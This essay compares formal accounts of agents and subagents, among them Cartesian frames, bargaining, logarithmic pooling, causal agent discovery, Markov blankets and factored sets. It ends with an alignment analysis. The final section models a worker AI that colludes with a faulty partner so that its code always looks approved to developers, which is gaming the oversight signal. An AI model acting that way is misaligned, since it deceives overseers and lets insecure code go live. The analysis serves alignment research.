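In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies that an agent can keep its incomplete preferences without losing anything, as long as it chooses between whole plans. His rule lets the agent follow any plan that is acceptable at the time, unless another acceptable plan was strictly better when judged from an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. With the right method of planning ahead, this holds even under uncertainty.

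Suppose David and John have a mushroom pizza and know they can swap it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. If they vote on each trade separately, John vetoes the first and they keep the mushroom. A single agent with the same preferences would compare the three possible outcomes. It would rule out mushroom, because pepperoni is better, and could end with either anchovy or pepperoni without forming a preference between them.

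This answers Wentworth and Lorell if the whole itself makes the choice, but it helps David and John less. Once they have the anchovy, David would rather stop, which would leave John worse off than if he had used his veto. So John needs a promise from David before he agrees to the first trade, the kind of contract Wentworth and Lorell describe. Incomplete preferences that are stable in a single agent can therefore be unstable in a committee that outwardly behaves the same way.

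Petersen also considers whether his agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. He argues that it would not when it knows which choices may lie ahead, since it follows a plan it was always permitted to choose. When it does not know, he proves limits on how far the process can go. For example, if no new options appear, no missing preference gets filled in. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that on this account the agent does all the completing at the first step, when it settles on a plan. The disagreement matters in practice because one proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown relies on their preferences staying incomplete.

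### Bargaining between the parts

A committee with vetoes can get stuck, and a contract leaves open how to divide the gains. Garrabrant returned to this problem in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), two years after his work on frames. There he groups together techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average, or equivalently the average of a logarithm. One is Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their utilities, measured from what each would get without an agreement. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) explains that the geometric mean of two utilities is the square root of their product, so maximising one also maximises the other.

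Garrabrant applies this to a married couple, whom he treats as one agent with two parts. Alice wants to move to Atlanta, and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. The following utilities are invented.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlanta** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Boston** | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **California** | 1 | 10 | 10 |

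If they must choose between Atlanta and Boston, Boston gives the higher product of their utilities. But if there is an 80% chance of the job and they need a plan in case it falls through, choosing Boston as the fallback gives Alice an expected utility of 1 and Bob 8.8, for a product of 8.8. Choosing Atlanta gives Alice 1.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 11.5. They should therefore plan on Atlanta, because Bob already does so well if the job comes through.

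This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing the same chance of California into both plans should not reverse the couple's preference. A fixed weighted sum of the two utilities would never reverse it. The product can also favour a lottery over each of its outcomes. A fair coin flip between Atlanta and Boston gives Alice an expected utility of 2 and Bob 2.5, and their product, 5, is higher than the product for either city.

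If Bob doesn't get the job, someone might offer to let the couple switch to Boston for a small fee. Garrabrant says they would refuse, even though they would have preferred Boston if California had not been an option, because they keep to the policy that was fair before they knew about the job. This applies the updateless view of observation to goals, since the possible world in which Bob got the job still counts after the couple learn that they are not in it.

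Critics object that Bob could have compensated Alice for moving to Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant assumes that the couple have no efficient way to do this. A deeper objection is that the product is a procedure for settling disputes, and calling its result "what the couple wants" confuses a fair decision with a preference. But if a single person can have conflicting desires, the same objection applies to that person, and most people would say that the person still has preferences.

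### Pooling probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, also combine parts by multiplication, but they multiply probabilities instead of utilities. They represent an agent as a probability distribution P over a finite set of outcomes, with a positive probability for each. The distribution describes both what the agent predicts and what it favours. Agents P₁, …, Pₙ with nonnegative weights β₁, …, βₙ that sum to one combine into

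P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This rule is the logarithmic pool.

A part's welfare from outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). Lee and colleagues choose this measure because training a language model amounts to maximising the log-probability it assigns to its data. A part benefits from joining if its expected welfare is higher under the pool than under its own distribution, so that its welfare gap

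Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

is positive. Here E_P is the average when outcomes follow P.

With only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions cannot both benefit from pooling. Let x₁ < x₂ be the probabilities they give to the first outcome. The pooled probability lies between these, and each agent gains when the outcome it favours becomes more probable. Pooling raises the first outcome's probability from x₁, which helps the first agent only if x₁ > 1/2, and lowers it from x₂, which helps the second agent only if x₂ < 1/2. These conditions cannot both hold, because x₁ < x₂.

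With three or more outcomes, everyone can benefit. In an invented example, Alice and Bob both like cake best and disagree about the alternatives.

| | cake | pie | ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% |
| **Bob** | 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% |
| **logarithmic pool, equal weights** | 95.3% | 2.35% | 2.35% |

Alice and Bob each almost rule out the other's second choice, so multiplication nearly eliminates both. Alice's expected welfare, calculated with natural logarithms, rises from −0.62 to −0.53, and Bob's rises by the same amount.

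If they averaged their probabilities instead, they would get 70%, 15% and 15%, and Alice's expected welfare would fall to −1.47. Lee and colleagues prove that under such a linear pool, no member can gain unless another loses. They compare the pool to choosing one member at random as dictator. The result follows from averaging over both the dictator and the member whose welfare we measure. When Pⱼ determines the outcome, no distribution has a higher expected log-probability than Pⱼ itself, so the weighted average of the members' welfare under the linear pool cannot exceed what they had on their own.

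Oddly, by this welfare measure, Alice would be better off if cake were almost certain than under her own distribution. Her expected welfare would then be close to −0.36. Much of her gain from joining Bob comes from the pool putting more probability on cake, and she could have gained more by shifting her own distribution further toward cake. Whether this gain counts as a benefit of cooperation depends on why she started with cake at 70%.

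Other theorems show that replacing an agent with subagents that pool to the same distribution leaves the overall pool unchanged. But a subagent can lose when the agent it belongs to benefits from joining a group, which gives one answer to Garrabrant and colleagues' first question. For some collections of agents, no choice of positive weights benefits every member. If a distribution can be split into parts that all strictly benefit, so can every sufficiently similar distribution.

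Lee and colleagues also prove that an agent, represented as almost any distribution, can be divided into any number of distinct subagents. Under mild conditions on the weights, one can specify some of the subagents in advance and add at least two more so that together they give the original agent. For instance, we could choose a spiteful model as one part of a polite language model and find other parts that cancel it out. Finding a decomposition is therefore weak evidence that the parts are real. Requiring every part to benefit makes the claim stronger.

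Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", the reported tendency of language models trained to have a desirable trait to become easier to push into the opposite one. Call the desirable part Luigi and suppose its weight rises by δ. Let vᵢ be part i's log-probabilities minus their average under P, and let ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ be the covariance of two parts under P. If the whole may change by at most a small amount ε, then, ignoring higher-order terms,

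δ⟨v_L, v_L⟩ + the sum over other parts i of Δβᵢ⟨vᵢ, v_L⟩ ≤ ε‖v_L‖,

where L is Luigi, Δβᵢ is the change in part i's weight and ‖v_L‖ is the square root of ⟨v_L, v_L⟩. If δ‖v_L‖ is larger than ε, the sum must be negative. The change must add weight to parts that oppose Luigi, or take weight from parts that agree with it. If the parts that agree keep their weight and only one part, Waluigi, opposes Luigi, then Waluigi's weight must increase.

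The result is little more than arithmetic. If one part gains influence while the whole barely changes, something else has to offset the gain. The result applies when fine-tuning keeps a model close to its original behaviour, as a common training penalty does, but not when training can change the behaviour as much as the added weight requires. A related theorem shows that, for a fixed small change to the model, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes strictly more, to first order, than reinforcing Luigi alone.

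These results are theoretical, and Lee and colleagues caution that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for components of a probability model. The components need not correspond to an identifiable circuit or persona in a trained network.

### Parts that want nothing

Garrabrant's definition of a subagent has the opposite problem, since it does not give the parts any goals. The powerless bystander, a driver cut off from a flooded road, and even the weather can count as subagents. It seems pointless to ask whether the values of such things match those of the whole.

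The objection is right that the word "subagent", in ordinary use, suggests a part with its own aims, which it might pursue at the expense of the whole. Nothing in *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* supports that suggestion, because C ◃ D concerns only how C's options affect the world through D's. Finding out whether a part has aims of its own requires looking at how it behaves or how it came about.

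The objection doesn't affect the guaranteed value, which doesn't depend on Bob wanting anything. If Alice can guarantee 5 against a hostile Bob, she can guarantee 5 against a Bob who is asleep, broken or choosing at random. But the results about bargaining apply only to parts with preferences, since a part without them can't veto a trade, sign a contract or receive a fair share. One therefore has to establish that the parts have goals before applying those theories to them.

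Wentworth's committee and the logarithmic pool give every part a goal, but only by definition. Wentworth derives the members' utilities from the preferences of the whole, so a single person who dislikes swapping pizzas would yield the same two members as a real committee with the same preferences. Under the pooling rule, a loaded die counts as an agent that favours sixes. A Cartesian frame at least requires the modeler to specify what each part can do. One can often check this without deciding what the part's goal is.

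## Deciding where an agent ends: frames compared with other formal accounts

Writing down a Cartesian frame requires first deciding what the agent is. Externalizing and internalizing can later move the boundary between agent and environment, but the theory has no test for whether the original boundary was in the right place. Other formal accounts offer tests based on causal experiments, statistics or an explicit list of assumptions. These tests can be compared using a thermostat, a familiar borderline case of an agent.

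In a made-up version of the case, each day is cold or mild, and the thermostat turns a heater on or off. The room is comfortable if the heater is on during a cold day or off during a mild one.

| | cold day | mild day |
|---|---|---|
| **always on** | cold, on | mild, on |
| **always off** | cold, off | mild, off |
| **on only when it is cold** | cold, on | mild, off |
| **on only when it is mild** | cold, off | mild, on |

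A working thermostat always follows the third row. If its frame contains only that row, it controls nothing and observes everything, like the powerless bystander. The rows could instead be the ways an electrician might wire the device. The matrix then has the same structure as the one for the person who can see the weather, and its agent observes the weather and controls whether the room is comfortable. The thermostat as built is an additive subagent of this larger agent, because the electrician has committed to one wiring. Both frames are accurate, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

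### Agents that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the flow perfectly, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if customers responded differently. Both may do exactly what a goal would require, so telling them apart takes more than watching them; one has to change something and see whether they respond.

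Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, left becomes the better choice and the mouse changes its rule.

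To express this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable in a causal model a "mechanism" variable that determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is.

1. Fix every variable except V and W by intervention. Vary W, and draw an arrow from W to V if V's distribution changes. Repeat this for every ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms.
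2. For each arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, cut W off from everything it directly affects. If V's mechanism can still respond, it responds to W for W's own sake.
3. Restore W's effects and cut V off from everything V directly affects. If V's mechanism stops responding, it was adapting because of what V could influence.
4. If the arrow passes both tests, label V a decision and W a utility. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

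For the mouse, the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule passes both tests. The arrow from the ice fails the first test, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its own position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. Suppose someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so there is no arrow into its rule and the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because it no longer changes.

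The causal test depends on which of the matrix's four rows the designers would have chosen if the heater had worked differently. A frame leaves this information out, since the matrix lists only what the designers could have built.

The procedure needs the results of interventions on every variable and every mechanism, and measuring a decision rule exactly would take infinitely many repetitions. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct model under five assumptions. For example, the agents must respond optimally to every intervention, and an experimenter must be able to give each mechanism any deterministic form.

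The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model of the thermostat and its designers includes temperature but omits comfort, the procedure labels temperature a utility. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the more basic objection that Kenton and colleagues leave "mechanism" undefined, so one can write essentially the same model with or without mechanism variables. Their algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper avoids this problem by giving its own definition in terms of ordinary causal models.

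The procedure can find several agents in one system. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the actor chooses actions and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The procedure finds two agents, because the actor's utility is the critic's prediction and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction. A coarser model that contains only the action, the resulting state and the reward has a single agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. But the models are separate, and no relation like ◃ connects the two agents to the single one. The procedure also fails if a human and a robot share one utility, because it then assigns all their decisions to a single agent. In a frame, the human and the robot could form a team and still be described separately.

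### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for a place where information has to pass. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates some variables from the rest. Once one knows the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside. To apply this to an organism or a machine, one divides the variables into internal states I, sensory states S, active states A and external states E, and requires that

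P(I, E | S, A) = P(I | S, A) × P(E | S, A).

For the thermostat, S is the thermometer reading, A is the position of the switch, I is the state of the circuit and E is the room and the weather. The equation holds if the thermometer and the switch are the only connections between the circuit and the room.

Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living systems act to minimise a measure of surprise. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) call the literature on this principle one of the most encompassing accounts of systems that perceive and act. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, use blankets to propose criteria for where a mind ends. By their criteria, minds have nested boundaries at several scales, and a boundary can extend beyond the individual to include objects in the environment.

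Blankets can therefore represent an agent inside another agent. One blanket might surround the thermostat and a larger one the whole heated house, with its outer walls and windows as the points of contact. But a brick can have a blanket too, since its surface separates its interior from the air. So a blanket around the thermostat shows at most where the agent would end if there were one.

Critics object that the free energy literature confuses a model with the thing it describes. A Markov blanket is a property of the variables in a statistical model, so the world may not contain a corresponding boundary. Suppose sunlight on the thermostat's casing sometimes jams the switch. A model that includes sunlight among the external states shows a leak in the blanket, but a model that omits sunlight may not. Anyone who claims that a blanket marks a physical surface therefore has to defend the choice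 of variables as well as the statistics.

Movement is a further difficulty, because a blanket is a fixed set of variables. If each variable describes one small region of space, a thermostat carried to another room is no longer inside its blanket. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) suggests looking for blankets among quantities that stay the same as the agent moves, and allowing a small amount of information, ε, to leak through. Some leakage is unavoidable, since an agent with a perfect boundary could not learn from its environment or cooperate with anyone.

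The post also describes a program that searches for agents in unlabelled recordings. It discards variables that rarely change, groups the rest by how much information they share, and tests whether each group has a blanket up to ε. If a test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. In simulations of simple machines, agents that shared resources or interacted soon merged into one. Machines that did exactly the same thing also counted as one agent, as a set of identical solar panels would.

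This method requires no experiments, but it needs long recordings that include the agents' internal states, and an unrecorded common cause can put the boundaries in the wrong place. The program divides the variables into separate groups, so it doesn't report both a team and its members. According to the post, the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

### Boundaries that an organism maintains

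In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Andrew Critch adds direction and persistence to the idea of a blanket. He divides the state of the world into an environment E, a boundary B and an interior V, which he calls the viscera. The boundary has an active part A, which the viscera mainly control, and a passive part P, which the environment mainly controls. Influence should leave the system through A and enter it through P.

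Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much. Infiltration is the information that the environment gives about the next state of the viscera and the active boundary, beyond what the system's own current state already gives:

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

One combines this quantity over time, for example by taking its average or maximum. Exfiltration is the corresponding outward leak from the viscera to the environment and the passive boundary.

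In an invented example, the thermometer always shows that the room is cold, and half the days are sunny. Sunlight jams the switch in the "off" position on half of the sunny days, and the switch is on the rest of the time. The reading and the current state of the circuit give no information about the sun, so infiltration equals the information that sunlight gives about the switch, which is about 0.31 bits per day. If sunlight jammed the switch on every sunny day, infiltration would be 1 bit per day.

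In Critch's account, a decision rule takes the current states of V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next states of V and A. The rule accounts for the environment only through the boundary, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. A living system must also act in ways that keep its decision rule approximately valid. Critch thinks organisms exist because they tend to preserve themselves as decision-makers. He rejects the assumption that they minimise surprise, partly because many organisms settle for what is good enough.

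Persistence alone does not rule out the thermostat. If a thermostat works for ten years, the same decision rule describes it well throughout. The same is true of a brick, whose rule is to stay as it is. Critch's informal definition is stricter because it requires a decision-making process that perpetuates the boundary, and a thermostat does little to keep itself intact. Critch avoids the word "agent" because he is interested in living systems, many of which are not very agentic.

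Infiltration also depends on which histories are likely. A thermostat that has always hung in a dark hallway has no infiltration from sunlight, even if sunlight would jam it immediately. If a "boundary" must be able to withstand a disturbance, identifying one requires knowing what would happen under interventions, as in Kenton and colleagues' test.

Leakage need not be harmful, either. Critch describes two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. Critch does not count this as a violation of Bailey's boundary, because Bailey's own decision rule leads it to open up. We can tell this from the decision rule, but not from the number of bits that cross the boundary.

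### Objects and states

Critch compares his model to a Cartesian frame that extends over time and divides the agent into viscera and boundary. In comments on Critch's post, Garrabrant agrees that a boundary separates an agent's interior from its environment. He says he had been treating this separation as symmetric and realized from Critch's arrows how important a mistake that was. But he objects to dividing the boundary into an active and a passive part, because both sides or neither may control some features. For example, both sides control the thermostat's switch if the residents can also operate it by hand. Critch replies that one could measure how much each side controls a feature and assign it to the side that controls it more.

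In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant's main distinction is between dividing up objects and dividing up states. One can describe a thermostat by listing its atoms and counting all other atoms as its environment. One can also describe it by its possible states, where the thermostat's state and the state of everything else together determine the state of the world. Every division of objects gives such a division of states, but some divisions of states don't come from any division of objects.

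Suppose a heater is either on or off and a window is either open or closed, which makes four possible states. Each state can also be identified by answering two questions, "is the heater on?" and "is exactly one of these true, that the heater is on or that the window is open?" The second answer depends on both objects, so no way of sorting the objects into groups produces this pair of questions. The boundary of a gene or an algorithm may be abstract in this way.

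In this post, "frame" has a narrower meaning than in the 2020 theory. Each state of the world must come from exactly one pair of agent and environment states, whereas in a Cartesian frame two pairs may give the same world and some worlds may never appear. The post also describes "thick" frames, in which agent and environment overlap. If both include the thermometer and the switch, their states can combine only when they agree about these shared parts. A Cartesian frame must give a world for every pair, so it cannot directly represent the overlap. One would first have to fix the shared parts, so that every agent state is again compatible with every environment state.

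### Agency relative to a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent has no answer until one has made certain choices. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal, and they consider these conditions one at a time.

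1. **Boundary.** Most systems have several plausible boundaries. A learning program could include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the last few layers. The choice can change important quantities, such as which policy is optimal.
2. **Source of action.** Whether an action originates in a system depends on the variables in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
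3. **Goal.** One can describe any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of setting the room to 20°C. Separating meaningful goals from trivial ones takes some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
4. **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that turns the heater on when it is cold is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.
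5. **Conclusion.** Agency requires all four conditions, and each depends on a choice, so agency depends on these choices too. Together they make up a reference frame.

The fifth step does not quite follow from the other four. Each condition might hold in some frames and fail in others without all four ever holding together. If a brick had a meaningful goal only in frames where it did not count as adapting, it would not be an agent in any frame. Showing that agency depends on the frame requires one frame where all four conditions hold and another where at least one fails. If the first three conditions hold for the thermostat, two frames can share its boundary, source of action and goal but differ in what counts as adaptation, so that it is an agent in one frame and not in the other.

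This establishes the conclusion for the thermostat, but other systems may be different. A human might satisfy the conditions in every reasonable frame, even though checking them requires choosing a frame. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a further claim. One could prefer the frame that best predicts what the system will do, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They leave open how to choose a frame, and they do not formally define a reference frame or prove their main claim.

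In Abel and colleagues' account, a reference frame is a set of standards for judging whether a system is an agent. A Cartesian frame includes a choice of boundary but no goal and no standard for adaptation, so it covers only part of what a reference frame must contain. However, Cartesian frames have morphisms and the subagent relation, which allow exact comparisons between different boundaries. Reference frames have no such relations, so Abel and colleagues' account allows several boundaries but does not define when one agent is part of another.

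### Why Garrabrant turned to factored sets

Kenton and colleagues' procedure takes a list of variables as given. Garrabrant's theory of finite factored sets is meant to work without such a list. He told AXRP that his main problem with causal graphs, which draw arrows from cause to effect between variables, is that they don't work well with abstraction. A Go player, for instance, predicts what will follow from a move and then makes it. If the prediction is an abstract version of what happens, one might draw an arrow from the outcome to the prediction, another from the prediction to the move, and a third from the move back to the outcome. These arrows form a loop, which causal graphs do not allow. Garrabrant hopes to avoid such loops by treating the prediction as a coarser variable than the outcome. In his theory, a coarser version of a variable never comes later than the detailed one.

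A coarser variable is a function of a more detailed one, and causal graphs handle such functions badly. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an average. Suppose a thermostat measures the temperature at ten points and sets its switch by the average, with occasional random errors. The switch is then independent of the ten temperatures given their average, and independent of the average given the temperatures. Under the standard rules for reading independence off a graph, any graph with both of these independences would also make the switch independent of the temperatures and their average together, which is false. So no causal graph of these variables represents exactly the right independences.

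A finite factored set consists of a finite set of possibilities and a way of splitting it into factors. Each factor is a question about which possibility is actual. The questions form a factorization if every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility.

Suppose a thermostat has either ordinary wiring, which turns the heater on when it is cold, or reversed wiring, which turns it on when it is mild. With two kinds of weather and two kinds of wiring, there are four possibilities. Weather and wiring form a factorization, as do weather and heater, and wiring and heater, since any two of the three determine the third. There is also a trivial factorization with a single question, "which of the four is it?".

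The choice of factors determines time and independence. The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X.

- X and Y are independent in structure if H(X) and H(Y) have no factor in common.
- X is before Y if H(X) is a subset of H(Y).

If weather and wiring are the factors, they are independent of each other, and both come before the heater because the heater's history contains both. If weather and heater are the factors instead, the wiring comes after both.

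More strangely, comfort comes before the heater. With weather and wiring as the factors, the room is comfortable exactly when the wiring is ordinary, so comfort has only wiring in its history. In this sense of time, a variable comes early if it depends on few factors, regardless of when it occurs. If the heater can break down, comfort depends on the weather, the wiring and whether the heater works, while the position of the switch depends only on the first two. The switch then comes before comfort, as one would expect.

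Learning a fact can also change a history. If we learn that the heater is on, the day must be either cold with ordinary wiring or mild with reversed wiring. Weather and wiring are then no longer independent, and the history of each, given this fact, contains both factors. The formal definition covers such cases by requiring that every combination of values still possible for the history's factors can occur with every combination still possible for the other factors.

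### Inferring the factors from data

Suppose 30% of days are cold, 90% of thermostats have ordinary wiring, and the two are independent. The heater is on 90% of the time on cold days but 10% on mild ones, so weather and heater cannot be independent factors. It is on 30% of the time with ordinary wiring and 70% with reversed wiring, so wiring and heater cannot be independent factors either. Of the three factorizations into two questions, only weather and wiring fits the data.

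If exactly half of all days are cold, the heater is on half the time with either wiring, so wiring and heater are independent in the data, although the heater still depends on the wiring. This coincidence disappears when the share of cold days changes, and structural independence excludes such coincidences. The main theorem in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper is that two variables are structurally independent, given a third, exactly when they are statistically independent, given the third, in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Because a single data set reflects only one distribution, it can still suggest the wrong structure.

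The 2024 paper reframes finite factored sets in terms of random variables and extends them. The theorem generalises a classical result about causal graphs to variables that are functions of one another, such as an average and the measurements behind it. The paper also shows how to turn any causal graph over finitely many discrete variables into a factored space. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values its direct causes can take. Ancestors in the graph become earlier variables in the factored space, and the independences the graph represents stay the same. The reverse conversion is not always possible, so factored spaces can represent more than causal graphs.

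In this construction, assigning some factors to an agent and the rest to its environment produces a Cartesian frame. In the graph where weather affects the heater, the weather has one factor and the heater has two, one for what it would do on a cold day and one for what it would do on a mild day. The heater's two factors give the four rows of the first matrix in this comparison, the weather's factor gives the two columns, and the eight combinations are the matrix's eight cells.

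An agent that has only some of a larger agent's factors is a multiplicative subagent of it. For instance, if the thermostat is a team, the factor for cold days could belong to one member, like the member that decides about the umbrella when it rains. A commitment removes possible answers instead of giving a whole factor to the environment, so factored spaces represent team members directly but have no factor that corresponds to a commitment.

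A factored space does not specify which factors belong to an agent. If the data supported only one factorization, that would at least limit where an agent's boundary could go, but Garrabrant no longer expects to find a single correct factorization. He also considers it a defect that finite factored sets cannot express the direction of information flow, which Critch's arrows do express.

| Account | Is the thermostat an agent? | An agent inside another agent | Data needed |
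|---|---|---|---|
| **Cartesian frames** | the modeler decides | yes, both team members and committed agents | none, but the modeler must know every outcome |
| **Kenton and colleagues** | not alone, but yes with its designers | only in separate models at different levels of detail | interventions on all variables and mechanisms |
| **Markov blankets** | it can have a boundary, which does not settle the matter | yes, as nested blankets | joint probabilities of the variables |
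| **Critch** | it has a boundary but hardly maintains it | yes, at several scales | probabilities of whole histories, and the direction of influence |
| **Abel and colleagues** | it depends on the reference frame | several boundaries, but no defined relation between them | none specified |
| **Factored spaces** | no answer | team members, once someone assigns the factors | joint probabilities, and assumptions about the factors |

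### Proposals from 2026

Recent papers still differ on whether a theory should find the boundary or take it as given. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) treats finding it as an optimisation problem. The environment may influence the inside of a system only through its boundary variables, and the best description is the choice of boundary and internal states that maximises the paper's measures of intelligence and consciousness. A thermostat would then have a definite boundary if one choice scored highest, but anyone who rejects those measures has no reason to accept that boundary.

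*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) places the boundary between levels of description. The agent's body and its environment form one system at the detailed level, and the agent is distinct because a law at a coarser level initiates its acts. The thermostat's circuit and the room would both belong to the detailed level, so drawing a line around the casing would not help to find an agent. Several agents can share one detailed level, which suggests they need not occupy separate parts of it.

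Two other papers have more modest aims. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) ranks three classes of information processing and argues that only systems capable of the highest can be agents. This condition can rule out a thermostat, but it cannot establish that any system is an agent. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) measures how a system and its surroundings respond when an experimenter disturbs each one. The experimenter must first specify the scale, the time horizon and, as with a Cartesian frame, the boundary between the system and its surroundings.

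## What the theory offers to AI alignment

Garrabrant's early drafts of *Embedded Agency* used the word "subagent" for two problems in AI alignment. Subsystem alignment is the problem of building one agent whose parts do not work against it. Robust delegation is the problem of handing power to a more capable successor that will still pursue the original agent's goals. Cartesian frames can express both as relations between a smaller agent and a larger one. This makes part of each problem precise but leaves out much of what makes it hard.

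### Parts that work against the whole

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why an agent might end up with parts that oppose it. It may split a task into subgoals, as when an agent that builds houses creates a part whose only goal is to build stairs. It may give a part a simpler stand-in for the overall goal because the part is too small to hold the whole goal. Or it may search through many possible programs and pick one that turns out to be an optimizer itself, which they call a mesa-optimizer. If the search was for a way to make pizza, the mesa-optimizer's goal may be only to knead dough, which worked well enough in the cases the search checked.

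In all three cases, the part affects the world through what the whole does, so the part's frame C is a subagent of the whole's frame D (C ◃ D). If C has at least one environment, the whole controls everything the part controls. One can also work out what the part can ensure by itself and what the other parts can ensure if that part turns against them.

The relation C ◃ D is the same whether an engineer wrote the part or a search found it, and whether its goal is to build stairs or houses. It therefore describes the setting in which subsystem alignment is a problem, but not whether the part is aligned.

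### A coordinator and two workers

In a hypothetical system, a coordinating model receives a request for software and assigns one of two worker models to write the code and the other to review it. Each worker is either sound or faulty. A sound worker writes good code and rejects bad code. A faulty worker writes code with a security hole and approves everything. There are three possible worlds: good code goes live, the reviewer blocks bad code, or bad code goes live.

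The whole system has eight options, because there are two assignments and each worker can be in one of two states. Merging duplicate rows leaves three.

| **The whole system** | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **the writer is sound** | good |
| **only the reviewer is sound** | blocked |
| **neither is sound** | bad |

The system can ensure any of the three outcomes. Worker 1's frame has the same outcomes, but the coordinator and worker 2 now belong to the environment.

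| **Worker 1** | 1 writes, 2 is sound | 1 writes, 2 is faulty | 2 writes, 2 is sound | 2 writes, 2 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sound** | good | good | good | blocked |
| **faulty** | blocked | bad | good | bad |

By being sound, worker 1 can ensure that no bad code goes live. It cannot ensure that good code goes live, because worker 2 may write bad code. It also cannot ensure that bad code goes live, because worker 2 may be sound. The same is true of worker 2, so bad code goes live only if both workers are faulty.

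The coordinator is in a weaker position.

| **The coordinator** | both are sound | only 1 is sound | only 2 is sound | both are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 writes, 2 reviews** | good | good | blocked | bad |
| **2 writes, 1 reviews** | good | blocked | good | bad |

Both rows contain all three worlds, so the coordinator can ensure only the trivial property that one of the three happens. Even a perfectly aligned coordinator has no way to keep bad code out, so alignment doesn't depend only on the model at the top of the hierarchy. Knowing which worker is faulty would help only if the other is sound, because the coordinator could then prevent bad code by always giving the writing to the sound worker. If both are faulty, bad code goes live whichever one writes it.

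Suppose the designers also let the coordinator cancel a release. This adds a row to the matrix with "blocked" in every column, so the coordinator can now ensure that no bad code goes live. The matrix shows which option was missing, though one could also have found it without Cartesian frames.

Training a worker can be read as an attempt to delete a row. If worker 1 can no longer be faulty, the whole system becomes an additive subagent of its earlier self, and "bad" disappears from its matrix. If training only makes the faulty option unlikely, the row remains and the guarantee against "bad" does not hold.

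### Doing the job and appearing to do it

Demski and Garrabrant ask how to tell a part of a system to do something rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing it. Coarsening, which describes the worlds in less detail, can express this difference. Suppose the developers see only whether the reviewer approved the code. The worlds "good" and "bad" then both become "approved", and "blocked" becomes "rejected".

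Suppose also that worker 1 can recognise whether worker 2 is faulty. Worker 1 then has the new option of being sound if worker 2 is sound and faulty otherwise.

| **Worker 1, as the developers see it** | 1 writes, 2 is sound | 1 writes, 2 is faulty | 2 writes, 2 is sound | 2 writes, 2 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sound** | approved | approved | approved | rejected |
| **faulty** | rejected | approved | approved | approved |
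| **match worker 2** | approved | approved | approved | approved |

Matching worker 2 is the only one of these options that ensures approval. In the detailed description, its row is good, bad, good, bad. If some of the training partners are faulty, developers who reward approval give worker 1 a reason to collude. If the developers test worker 1 only with sound partners, matching looks exactly like the sound option, even in the detailed description.

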